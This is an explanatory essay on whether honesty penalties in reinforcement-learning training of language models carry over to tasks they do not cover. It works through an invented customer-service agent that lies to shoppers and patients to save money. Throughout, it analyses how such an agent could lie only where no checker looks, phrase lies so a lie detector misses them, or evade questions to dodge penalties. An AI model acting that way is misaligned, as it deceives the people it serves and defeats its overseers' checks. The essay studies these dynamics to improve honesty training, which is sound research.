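# Whether Honesty Penalties in AI Training Carry Over to Tasks They Do Not Cover

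## What an honesty penalty covers and what it leaves out

An honesty penalty is a deduction from a language model's training reward when a checker flags the model's output as deceptive. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by scoring their answers and making the high-scoring kinds more likely, and sometimes a lie scores well. A penalty is meant to discourage such lies, but developers can apply it only where a checker can detect them, which leaves out much of what a model does. The practical question is whether this training also makes a model more honest on the tasks left out, or only on those where lies were penalized.

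Suppose a company uses one AI agent to handle customer service for both a retailer and a health insurer. The agent earns reward for saving its client money, which it can do by lying. It might tell a shopper that opened packages never qualify for a card refund, or tell a patient that the deadline for a claim has passed. The company can check the agent's statements about refunds against the order record and the retailer's short published policy, so it deducts reward for lies about refunds. It has not built a similar check for insurance claims, so the agent loses no reward for lying about them.

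### From a prompt to an update

The training method is reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the version behind today's reasoning models as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the model toward the correct ones, repeated on the same data. A common algorithm for the adjustment is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains that GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, meaning all the answers sampled for the same prompt, and reinforces the ones above average.

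As an invented example, suppose the agent writes four replies to a shopper who wants a card refund. Two lie to avoid paying the refund and earn a reward of 1 each. The other two tell the truth, pay the refund and earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the lies score above it and the update makes lying more likely. If the company deducts 2 for every lie it catches, and catches both, the lies score −1, the average drops to −0.5, and the same update rule makes honesty more likely. If it catches only one, the caught lie scores 1 below the average, the uncaught lie 1 above it, and the truthful replies exactly at the average. On balance, that update favours neither lying nor honesty, but it does favour whatever distinguished the uncaught lie from the caught one.

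In symbols, the reward for an answer is

reward = task reward − λ × (1 if the prompt is covered and the checker catches a lie, otherwise 0).

The penalty weight λ is the size of the deduction relative to task reward, here 2. The detection rate d is the probability that the checker catches a lie on a covered prompt, and coverage c is the share of training prompts on which the penalty applies. If the penalty applies only to prompts about refunds, and these make up six in ten of the agent's training prompts, c is 0.6. The average penalty for a lie about refunds is then d × λ, while for a lie about insurance it is zero, however large λ is.

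Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a scheme of this kind, in which an undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Their checker was a lie detector, a classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is deceptive. It caught about 35% of lies when they allowed no false alarms, and 99.8% when they let it flag a quarter of truthful answers.

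The update also needs replies with different scores. If all four replies lie and the company catches all four, they score the same and GRPO does not favor any of them. A penalty on refund lies can therefore teach the agent honesty only if the agent already tells the truth about refunds sometimes. For the same reason, Lambert notes, many developers who train models on mathematics keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

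Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward. Developers train the model to imitate good answers to example questions, so they can encourage honesty only through their choice of examples. They might sample many answers, keep the ones that a judge scores as most honest and fine-tune on those. Some honesty experiments do this instead of applying a penalty, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether honesty penalties carry over to other tasks.

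The other piece is KL regularization, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The developer maximizes reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has drifted from the original. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. If the agent was fairly honest to begin with, this term makes it harder for the agent to learn to lie about insurance, even if the honesty penalty doesn't cover that topic. But developers compute the term on training prompts, so it gives no direct protection on topics that the training leaves out. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped it to let their models explore more freely.

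### A lie is not a mistake

A penalty for dishonesty has to target lies, and not every false statement is a lie. If the agent misreads the refund policy and turns down a shopper who qualifies, it has made an error but hasn't lied. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say a model lies when it makes a statement that differs from what it believes, intending someone to accept the statement as true. They call a model inaccurate when its belief is false. This distinction matters for carry-over because a company that penalized every false statement about refunds might end up with an agent that knows the refund rules better, and there is no reason to expect that knowledge to help with an insurance claim.

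Philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything in the human sense. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. They ask the same neutral question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and don't count a lie if the answers disagree. Models' activations also provide some evidence of belief. In one of their logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model until it bluffed nearly every time, but a simple classifier they had fitted to its activations before the training could still identify the right answer.

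For an agent like the one in the example, the check can be fairly simple. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test of customer-service agents in eight domains, including retail refunds and health-insurance claims. Before any conversation starts, the model receives the policy and the customer's record and has to state what the customer is owed. The prompt includes the sentence "There is no customer present and nothing is at stake". The model then gets a simulated customer to talk to and a private note about the company's wish to avoid cash refunds, which never mentions lying. If the model answered the neutral question correctly and then denies the refund, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. The order is important because the incentive might bias an answer given after the note.

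The check establishes only whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. An agent that concedes the refund but invents a handling fee has also made a false claim, and the neutral question did not cover fees. Such cases are not rare, since the agent had disclosed the owed option at some point in about a third of the conversations with a lie under the business incentive. Excluding those conversations lowers the overall lying rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. A control condition with no incentive helps address this gap, since false claims of any kind appeared in at most 2.1% of its conversations.

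Ren and colleagues count an evasive answer as neither honest nor a lie. Their main score is one minus the share of lies, so it improves when a model evades questions it would otherwise have lied about. An agent that learned to answer every refund question with "let me look into that" would score very well.

Training can also use measures of belief directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that a score called belief misalignment tracked human judgments of deception more closely than the other measures it compared. Using this score as the reward in reinforcement learning reduced deception substantially.

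### Why the penalty never reaches everything

Some truths are hard to check even in programming. Bottman and Oblomkov consider a model that has to say whether a piece of code is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the code fails, a computer can confirm the answer by running the code. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct", because code that passes them may still have faults. A model trained with a reward that relies on tests will therefore be rewarded for answering "correct" about every faulty program that the tests miss. A penalty can thus cover some wrong answers in a task and leave out others. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) makes the general point that in many real tasks nobody has a definitive label for whether the model broke a rule, and that with such a label the developer could simply penalize the violation.

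Money is the other usual explanation. The AI judge in KnownLieBench cost about one cent per conversation, so judging a million of them would cost roughly $9,900, which is little for a large laboratory. The expensive part is probably preparing what the judge depends on. Each of the 112 cases has a written rule behind it and a customer record that settles what is owed, and human annotators checked every case against its source. The company in the example would need the same rules, records and checks for insurance before it could fairly penalize anything there. Even then the judge would make mistakes. People reviewing a sample of its verdicts rejected 9.3% of its lie labels, and in training each of those labels would have penalized an agent for a lie it did not tell.

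Cundy and Gleave build the cost problem into their experiment by assuming that cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer if they miss the deception, while expensive labellers always notice it. A developer wants to pay for as few expensive labels as possible, so they used them on 5% of the examples, enough to train the lie detector, and afterwards only on answers that the detector flagged.

Other gaps exist because nobody thought of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training that gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting so. The tasks covered "a few settings" where earlier models had been notably deceptive: coding jobs with an impossible obstacle, broken tools, and requests with a missing input, such as an absent image. This training rewarded candour instead of penalizing lying, but its coverage was just as partial. A developer can hardly penalize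 a behaviour before anyone has noticed it. When OpenAI later tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added two behaviours to its deception evaluations that it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The second would have been hard to predict. Both were added as tests, not penalties.

### Unpenalized and unseen domains

The insurance claims in the example could fall outside the penalty in two ways. The company could train its agent on both refund requests and insurance claims but penalize lies only in the refund requests. Insurance would then be an unpenalized domain, meaning that it appears in the training data and lying about it is still rewarded. Or the company could train the agent only on refunds and give it its first insurance claims after training ends, which would make insurance an unseen domain, at least for this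 round of training.

In an unpenalized domain, training still rewards lying. Whatever honesty the agent learns from refunds, each batch of insurance prompts in which it sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth trains it back toward lying. It may well learn to be honest about refunds and deceptive about insurance. In an unseen domain, no reward for lying counteracts the honesty training, so the outcome depends on how far that training generalizes. Lambert gives reasons to expect either broad or narrow generalization. Training on problems with checkable answers improves models on some kinds of problem they never practised, yet developers of the open model Tülu 3 ran reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and its other abilities stayed about the same. Both observations concern skill, and honesty may behave differently.

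Evidence about one kind of domain is weak evidence about the other. Honesty that spreads to an unseen domain might still collapse once lying is rewarded there, and if honesty fails to spread to a domain where lying is rewarded, it might still spread to one where it isn't. The following sections therefore identify which kind of domain each study tests. A commercial model faces both, since its training rewards many answers that nobody checks for lies and its users give it tasks its training didn't cover.

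### Measuring spillover

Spillover is the change in lying in uncovered domains that training on covered ones causes. To put a size on it, compare two training runs that are identical except that one has the penalty and the other, the control run, does not. Then divide the fall in lying in the uncovered domain by the fall in the covered one:

spillover ratio = (uncovered lying in control − uncovered lying with penalty) ÷ (covered lying in control − covered lying with penalty).

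A ratio of 1 means that lying fell by as many percentage points in insurance as in refunds. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Run | Lies about refunds | Lies about insurance | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no penalty | 40% | 40% | – |
| Penalty, honesty spreads in part | 10% | 25% | 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 |
| Penalty, no spread | 10% | 40% | 0 ÷ 30 = 0 |
| Penalty, lying about insurance grows | 10% | 49% | −9 ÷ 30 = −0.3 |

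The last row is the one for the company to fear. Its refund figures look excellent, and they are the only figures it checks.

The penalty's effect has to be measured against a control run trained without it, rather than against the model before training, because training itself can make a model lie more. Suppose the agent lied 20% of the time in both domains at the start, and training without a penalty raised that to 40%. In the second row, it ends at 25% on insurance. That is 5 points more lying than before training, but 15 points less than in the control run. Training without a penalty can increase lying in an unseen domain too, if a model that learns to lie about refunds also starts lying elsewhere. Some of what looks like honesty spreading may therefore be the penalty preventing dishonesty from spreading.

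The ratio should be reported with the raw lying rates. If a penalty lowers lying about refunds by only 2 points, a chance drop of 2 points in insurance gives a perfect score of 1. Chance changes can be large. KnownLieBench ran three models a second time under the same business incentive, with eight scored cases in each domain, and the lying rate in a single domain changed by 9 points on average, as much as the whole rise in the table's last row.

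## What reward maximization predicts when only some tasks are penalized

A first prediction of the spillover ratio comes from calculating which behaviour earns the most reward and assuming that training produces it. The prediction depends on whether the trained model can behave differently on covered and uncovered prompts.

Suppose refunds now make up only a quarter of the customer-service agent's training prompts, so c = 0.25, and the rest concern insurance, an unpenalized domain. A lie earns g more task reward than the truth, with g = 1 in both domains. The checker catches a lie about a refund with probability d = 0.8, and each caught lie reduces the reward by λ. On average, then, a lie about insurance earns g more reward than the truth, and a lie about a refund earns g − λd more. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the probability it gives to each answer to each prompt.

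### A policy that tells refunds from insurance

Suppose the policy can set its rate of lying separately in each domain. Lying about refunds lowers expected reward once λd exceeds g, which here happens when λ is above 1.25. Lying about insurance gains 1 whatever λ is. The share of prompts on which the agent lies therefore falls from 100% to 1 − c, or 75%, and a penalty of 100 lowers it no further than a penalty of 1.3. This policy is an if-else compromise, honest where lying is penalized and deceptive elsewhere.

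Economists proved a similar result about employees in 1991: workers shift effort toward the tasks that their employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend this to AI systems, proving that an optimized agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation misses. Their proof assumes a fixed amount of effort, so effort spent on one thing is unavailable for another. Honesty about refunds doesn't use up anything that honesty about insurance needs, which is why lying about insurance doesn't increase in the calculation above. It could increase if the company rewarded total savings against a monthly target, because each honest refund would then leave more savings to make up elsewhere.

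Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as agents gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and many pairs can fail in their own ways, while the evaluation budget probably grows more slowly. If the same holds for opportunities to lie, the share of prompts that no penalty can reach, 1 − c, grows as agents become more useful.

### A policy with one tendency to lie

Now suppose the policy has a single probability of lying, which applies to every prompt. The average gain from a lie is

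c(g − λd) + (1 − c)g = g − cdλ.

Lying increases reward until λ exceeds g/(cd), which is 5 in the example. Above that value, the policy that maximizes reward never lies, even about insurance, where nobody checks.

The agent is then like a taxpayer who knows how often audits happen but not who will be audited. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) analyzes such an agent's incentives. The agent gains V if a non-compliant proposal slips past an auditor and loses L if the auditor detects it. Ignoring the effort of preparing a report, cheating is no longer worthwhile once p(V + L) exceeds V, where p is the overall chance of detection, including the chance that an audit happens at all. This is the same threshold, with p in place of cd and V + L in place of λ, because an agent caught in that model forfeits V and also loses L.

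| Penalty weight λ | Lying, domains told apart | Lying, one shared tendency | Reward gained by telling domains apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 75% | 0% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 75% | 0% | 0.75 |

For weights between 1.25 and 5, the policy that can tell the domains apart is more honest than one with the same tendency in both. The shared policy faces three insurance prompts for every refund prompt, and its gains from dishonesty on the three outweigh the expected penalty on the one. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, reached a related conclusion about exams by analogy with police and speeding drivers. When people find compliance costly, their incentives should be concentrated. If students struggle to learn, a school should therefore tell them exactly what the test will contain, because the same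 incentive spread over the whole syllabus may be too weak to make them study any of it.

Real policies probably fall between these extremes. The agent might treat all requests for money back alike, whether for a blender or a pharmacy bill, but handle disputes about surgery differently. Within any group of prompts that the policy treats alike, lying stops once λ exceeds g/(c′d), where c′ is the covered share of that group. If 60% of the requests for money back are shop refunds, the threshold for that group is about 2.1. A penalty of 2.5 would make the agent honest about pharmacy bills but leave it lying about surgery. On this account, honesty spreads to uncovered prompts to the extent that the policy fails to distinguish them from covered ones, so a more capable model, which can draw finer distinctions, should show less spillover.

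### What the distinction is worth

The last column of the table is the extra reward, averaged over all training prompts, that a policy gains by learning to tell the domains apart. With λd above g, the best policy that can do so earns (1 − c)g more than complete honesty, by lying only about insurance. A policy that cannot do so has to choose between lying everywhere, for g − cdλ, and lying nowhere, for 0. Subtracting the better of these gives

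c(λd − g) while λ is between g/d and g/(cd), and (1 − c)g above that.

Decision theorists call such a difference the value of information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) likewise defines a decision maker as having an incentive to observe a fact if knowing it before acting would raise expected reward. Here the useful fact is whether a prompt belongs to the covered domain.

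Raising the penalty to λ = 6 makes honesty everywhere earn more reward than lying everywhere, the agent's old behaviour, by 0.2 per prompt. But lying only about insurance earns 0.75 more than honesty everywhere, and raising λ further doesn't change that difference.

If price is the only obstacle to checking insurance claims, the company can remove the third option by spreading the same number of checks at random over both domains, so that nothing in a prompt reveals whether the checker will look at the answer. Any λ above 5 then makes honesty the best policy in both domains, however capable the agent is.

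In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about models that report how much each part of their input influenced their answer. An auditor with a limited budget tests some of these claims by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. If the auditor concentrates on the parts that the model called important, a blank report, which calls nothing important, escapes the audit and outscores a truthful one, because even a truthful report loses points to noise in the tests. If every part has some chance of being tested whatever the report says, the truthful report scores higher. When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial models the payoffs, the models almost always switched between blank and truthful reports as the audit rule changed. The models were responding to a description of the rule and had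 not been trained under it, but the result suggests that current models can work out such incentives when someone states them.

Random checks require a checker that works in both domains, though. If the company can review only one insurance conversation in twenty, by hand, the penalty for a lie caught there must exceed 25 for that penalty alone to deter lying about insurance. If the company has no way to establish the truth about insurance, it can't use random checks there.

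### Adding a pull toward the starting behaviour

So far the best policy has always been all or nothing within a group of prompts. KL regularization makes the predictions smoother. The optimum has a well-known form, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates and proves: multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the choice is simply between a lie and the truth, this becomes

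log-odds of lying = starting log-odds + (expected reward for lying − expected reward for truth)/β.

The log-odds of lying are the natural logarithm of the probability of lying divided by the probability of telling the truth. Suppose β is 0.5 and the agent lies 10% of the time before training, so its log-odds are −2.2. Lying about insurance gains 1 in reward, which adds 1/β = 2 to the log-odds and raises them to −0.2, or lying on about 45% of prompts. With λ at 2.5, lying about refunds loses 1 on average, which lowers the log-odds by 2 to −4.2, or about 1.5% of prompts. If a single tendency to lie is shared across both domains, the average gain of 0.5 raises the log-odds by 1 to −1.2, or about 23% of prompts in each domain.

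| Penalty weight λ | Lies about refunds, domains told apart | Lies about insurance, domains told apart | Lies in both, one shared tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 1.5% | 45% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 45% | 1.5% |

The row for λ = 0 is the control run. Relative to it, the spillover ratio at every weight is 0 if the policy distinguishes the domains and 1 if it has one shared tendency to lie. The shared tendency is now a weighted compromise between the reward for lying and the penalty across all contexts, so there is no longer a sharp threshold. At λ = 5, where lying stopped abruptly in the earlier calculation, the reward and penalty cancel, and the agent lies as often as it did before training.

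The strength of the KL term also affects which kind of policy lies more overall. At λ = 2.5 and β = 0.5, the policy that tells the domains apart lies on 34% of all prompts, and the policy with a shared tendency lies on 23%. At β = 0.1, where the KL term is much weaker, they lie on 75% and 94% respectively, close to the all-or-nothing results.

### Why any spillover has to come from somewhere else

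The KL-regularized objective is an average over training prompts, and each prompt's term depends only on the answers to that prompt. A policy that can choose its answers to each prompt independently can therefore maximize every term separately. A penalty on answers about refunds changes only the best answers about refunds. Any spillover into an unpenalized domain must then arise because the model uses the same parameters for both domains, or because training ended before the model had learned to treat them separately.

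Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove both parts of this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* for a related problem, in which a model chooses between answering a question and abstaining, and loses reward for wrong answers. If every prompt has its own adjustable log-odds, training settles at the value given by the formula above, and penalties on hard questions don't affect easy ones. If the prompts share a bias term, penalties on hard questions also push the model toward abstaining on easy ones. In their live test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

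Their analysis also suggests how such an effect could last. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, carries a factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the behaviour. For lying, this factor is 0.25 when the agent lies half the time and about 0.001 when it lies once in a thousand answers, so learning slows by a factor of about 250. The same factor multiplies the KL term's contribution to the gradient. Suppose the agent has a shared tendency to lie on both tasks, and a heavy penalty nearly eliminates it before the policy has learned to distinguish insurance from refunds. Lying only about insurance would still earn more reward, but training would now produce very few lies to reinforce. It might end long before finding that policy, though it might still find it given enough steps. Che and colleagues saw a 7-billion-parameter model escape from abstention late in training,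 as predicted, in a single run.

Some direct evidence suggests that updates start out shared across items and separate later. In the logic task of Bottman and Oblomkov, a model judges whether a statement follows from given rules and is rewarded for a "yes" without a proof. Before training, an update on one item moved the model's verdicts on other items almost equally, whichever answer was right for them. When the reward only slightly favoured honesty, the share of honest verdicts first fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, because updates on items where "yes" was correct also pushed the model towards "yes" on the others. The share recovered to between 94% and 98% once the verdicts on those items had settled and training on them no longer affected the rest. Spillover measured early in such a run would therefore differ from spillover measured at the end.

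### False alarms make a heavy penalty expensive

A large λ also penalizes honesty, because a checker flags some truthful answers. Otherwise, the company could set λ at 1,000 and hope for a shared tendency. If the checker flags a truthful answer with probability f, an honest answer about a refund loses fλ on average, and the advantage of lying becomes g − λ(d − f). With f at 0.1, the weight needed to stop lies about refunds rises from 1.25 to about 1.4, and the weight needed to stop a shared tendency to lie rises from 5 to about 5.7. At a weight of 5.7, an honest answer about a refund loses an average of 0.57, more than half of what a lie would have gained.

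This matters most if the agent has a third way to respond. Suppose that "let me look into that" never sets off the checker, and that a truthful answer earns 0.3 more task reward than this evasion. Once λ is above 3, fλ exceeds 0.3, and a policy that distinguishes the domains earns more reward by evading every question about refunds. A company that set λ to 6, hoping for honesty everywhere, could end up with an agent that evades questions about refunds and lies about insurance.

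A more sensitive checker can stop lying with a smaller penalty weight, but it also penalizes more truthful answers. At its strictest setting, Cundy and Gleave's detector caught 35% of lies with no false alarms, and stopping a shared tendency to lie at 25% coverage would take a weight of about 11. At its loosest setting, it caught 99.8% of lies but flagged a quarter of truthful answers. A weight of about 5.4 would then be enough, but each truthful answer on a covered task would lose 1.3 in reward on average.

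Cundy and Gleave mostly avoid this problem because their expensive labellers clear the truthful answers that the detector flags, so false alarms add to labelling costs instead. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also test a cheaper variant that gives every flagged answer a negative reward without review. They warn that false alarms can become impractically common when the detector's training data don't match the task. A company that tried to raise c by using its refund checker on insurance claims would run that risk.

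Too strong an incentive can also distort answers without any false alarms. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, two models learned a general habit of saying "buggy" rather than honesty when the expected reward for that verdict on a faulty program was three times the reward for saying "correct". By the end of training, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%.

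### What the arithmetic leaves out

The thresholds assume that every lie about a refund has the same 80% chance of being caught. In practice, some phrasings may be less likely to be caught than others. Suppose the checker always misses the wording used in one in five of the agent's initial lies and always catches the rest. In the KL example, the rate of lying about refunds then ends at about 14% instead of 1.5%, with almost all of the lies in the wording the checker misses, and no increase in λ lowers that rate appreciably. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under their scheme still lies wherever it can escape the detector. With their rewards, the threshold under the equal-risk assumption is a detection rate of one third, but their GRPO-trained models mostly lied whenever the rate was below about 0.7.

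The arithmetic also assumes that training responds to the size of the penalty. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage over its group by the spread of rewards in the group, and Che and colleagues show that this can cancel the effect of the chosen weight. If a group contains one lie and the rest are truthful, the result depends only on whether the lie scored above or below the others, so a caught lie is discouraged equally whether λ is 2 or 200. For a shared tendency, rare lies then become rarer only if the checker catches more than half of them across all prompts, that is, if cd is above 0.5. In the example cd is 0.2, so no weight would eliminate the agent's lying. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division, as Bottman and Oblomkov did.

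The most serious omission is domains the agent never sees in training. If the company trains the agent only on refunds, a policy that lies about every insurance claim earns exactly as much training reward as one that never lies about them. Reward maximization therefore predicts nothing about insurance without an added assumption about how the two domains are connected inside the model.

If the tendency to lie is shared across tasks, leaving insurance out of training helps. The penalty then covers every training prompt, so c is 1, and a weight just over 1.25 produces honesty everywhere, compared with 5 when training includes unpenalized insurance prompts. A developer might therefore get a more honest model by not training on tasks they cannot check, though the model would be less skilled at those tasks. But that depends on whether a tendency learned on refunds extends to prompts the model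 never trained on, which the reward function alone does not determine.

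## Why training on some tasks changes behaviour on others

Because the customer-service agent uses the same parameters for both tasks, an update that makes it less likely to lie to a shopper also slightly changes its answers about insurance. Whether those answers become more honest depends on whether the update weakened a general tendency to lie or altered only how the agent talks about refunds.

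### Two kinds of compromise

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario about rapid AI progress, considers what happens when training pulls a model toward several goals at once. Agent-3, the imagined future system it discusses, might end up following its developers' written rules, seeking reward, or pursuing some mixture of goals. The mixture could be a weighted compromise, in which the model trades the goals off against each other everywhere, or an if-else compromise, in which it follows different goals in different contexts. Kokotajlo says the forecasters are extremely uncertain about which outcome to expect.

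An agent with a weighted compromise between honesty and saving money would tell the truth when little money is at stake and lie when the sum is large, for both refunds and insurance claims. An agent with an if-else compromise would be honest about even the most expensive refund and lie about a ten-dollar insurance claim. In principle, the company could tell the two agents apart by varying the amount at stake in each domain.

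Kokotajlo argues that honesty may be harder to train than helpfulness, because graders can usually see whether an AI finished its task but often can't tell whether it was honest. When graders mistake an answer that only seems honest for an honest one, training rewards it. A model trained this way might learn to be honest only about what its graders can check.

The model might also learn a looser idea of honesty that allows misleading people with literally true statements. For example, an agent penalised for lying about refunds might stop misstating the policy but still not mention the refund a shopper is owed. If it then behaved the same way on insurance tasks, a test that counted only false statements would record this as honesty spreading.

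### An equation for traits the reward does not target

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact formula for how much a trait changes in one training update. The formula is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. Selection often changes traits that nobody selected for. When the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, they also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking when it happens in language models. In an agent penalized only for lies about refunds, honesty about insurance would be a hitchhiking trait.

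The derivation is short. Take a fixed set of prompts, here insurance claims. Let P(x, a) be the probability of drawing prompt x from the set and getting answer a from the model. Let s(x, a) be 1 if the answer is a lie and 0 otherwise, so that the lying rate T is the average of s. An update changes each probability from P to P′. The reweighting ω = P′/P is the factor by which an answer became more or less likely. With E meaning an average under the old probabilities, the new lying rate is

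T′ = Σ P′s = Σ Pωs = E[ωs].

The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1, and the change in lying is

T′ − T = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is negative, and lying falls, when the update makes lies less likely relative to other answers.

The full equation has a second term, E[ωΔs], called transmission, which covers cases where the update changes the score of an unchanged answer. Soubki and colleagues point out that this term is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the output. A false statement about a deadline is false whichever version of the model produces it, but whether it is a lie depends on what the model believes about the deadline. If training changed that belief, the same statement could go from a lie to an honest mistake, and the transmission term would no longer be zero.

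Suppose that one update on refund prompts has the following effect on the agent's answers to a typical insurance claim.

| Answer | Probability before | Reweighting ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: the deadline has passed | 20% | 0.80 | 16% |
| Lie: the policy excludes this treatment | 20% | 1.05 | 21% |
| Truth | 60% | 1.05 | 63% |

Here E[ωs] is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and E[s] is 0.40, so the covariance is −0.03. Lying falls by 3 points overall, although one of the two lies becomes more common. The deadline lie might become less common because it resembles the agent's lie to shoppers that the return window has closed.

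The total change over a run is the sum of the covariances from its updates. If the penalized run and the control run start from the same model, the spillover ratio can be calculated from their total changes in each domain.

### A test with unreliable hints

Soubki and colleagues checked the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four answer options, and the reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. Each prompt included a user's guess, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the run, except in a control condition with no guesses. They measured sycophancy on 512 other questions by changing which wrong answer the user suggested and seeing how far the model's answers followed the suggestion.

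One of the three runs with 50% accurate hints ended up copying almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. In the runs trained with 10% or 25% accurate hints, or without hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess among four options, so copying it would have gained the model nothing. In every condition, the sum of the covariances was within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over the three runs.

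Copying a hint is not lying, so the experiment is better evidence about the equation than about honesty. But it does show how far training can end from the policy that gets the most reward. Models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, while copying hints that are right half the time gets only about half the possible reward. One run still ended up copying, which a calculation of the best policy would not have predicted.

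### Where the reweighting comes from

The company can't use the Price equation to predict whether honesty will spread to insurance. To calculate ω for insurance answers, it has to compare the model before and after the update, and by then it could measure the lying directly. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and say that forecasting would need further assumptions. In their simplest simulation, every prompt has its own parameters, so for prompts outside the training batch ω is 1, the covariance is 0 and training doesn't change the model's behaviour.

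*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which examines how reinforcement learning narrows a model to a single strategy, derives a formula for the effect of one prompt on another in a real model. In simplified form, a small update on one training prompt gives an answer to some other prompt the reweighting

ω ≈ 1 + η × Σ (probability of training answer × K × its advantage),

where the sum runs over possible answers to the training prompt. The learning rate η sets the size of the update, and an answer's advantage is how far its reward exceeds the average. K, called a kernel, measures how much making the training answer more likely also makes the other answer more likely. If K is large between lies about return windows and lies about claim deadlines, penalizing the lies about return windows makes those about deadlines rarer too.

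A simplified version shows how the kernel interacts with the penalty. Suppose an update on refunds changes the tendency to lie about insurance k times as much as an equally strong update on insurance would. Suppose also that the agent lies equally often in both domains at the start. Any positive k then gives some spillover relative to the control run. But where insurance is an unpenalized domain, lying about it actually falls in the first update only if

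λ > (g/d) × (1 + (1 − c)/(ck)).

With the earlier values of g = 1, d = 0.8 and c = 0.25, the required weight is 5 when k is 1, the same threshold as for a single shared tendency to lie. It rises to 8.75 when k is 0.5 and to about 39 when k is 0.1. If the training includes no insurance prompts, it never directly rewards lying about insurance, so such lying starts to fall once λ passes 1.25, for any positive k.

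Later updates are less favourable to honesty in unpenalized domains. Once the agent rarely lies about refunds, training on refund prompts changes it little, but it is still rewarded for lying on insurance prompts. Honesty that spread to an unpenalized domain early in training could therefore fade. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task suggests that the kernel can also shrink during training.

Some forecasting may still be possible. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained another small model on word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activations. Features that were more active in correct answers before training generally became more active during training, and those that were less active in correct answers generally became less active. But they measured this on new problems of the same kind, so the result doesn't show whether a correlation on one task predicts change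 on another.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines a related problem, which is how to identify the training pressures that make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying those pressures, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups and models. The aim is to find what makes misaligned traits spread so that developers can address the cause. For the company in the example, this breakdown could show how much the reward for saving money increased lying about insurance and how much the refund penalty reduced it, whereas the lying rate alone shows only the net result.

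### The case for broad learning

One argument for broad learning is that "don't lie" is a simpler rule than "don't lie to shoppers about refunds" and fits the penalized examples just as well. When the penalty covers many domains, every one of them can also strengthen the broad rule, while only refund prompts strengthen the rule about refunds.

Honesty isn't the only simple rule, though. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that are simple and also get the highest possible reward in training, with reward-seeking as one example. An agent that always tries to say whatever will score best tells the truth about refunds and lies about insurance. This looks like an if-else compromise, but the agent has the same goal in both cases. A preference for simple rules could therefore lead to the outcome the company wants to avoid.

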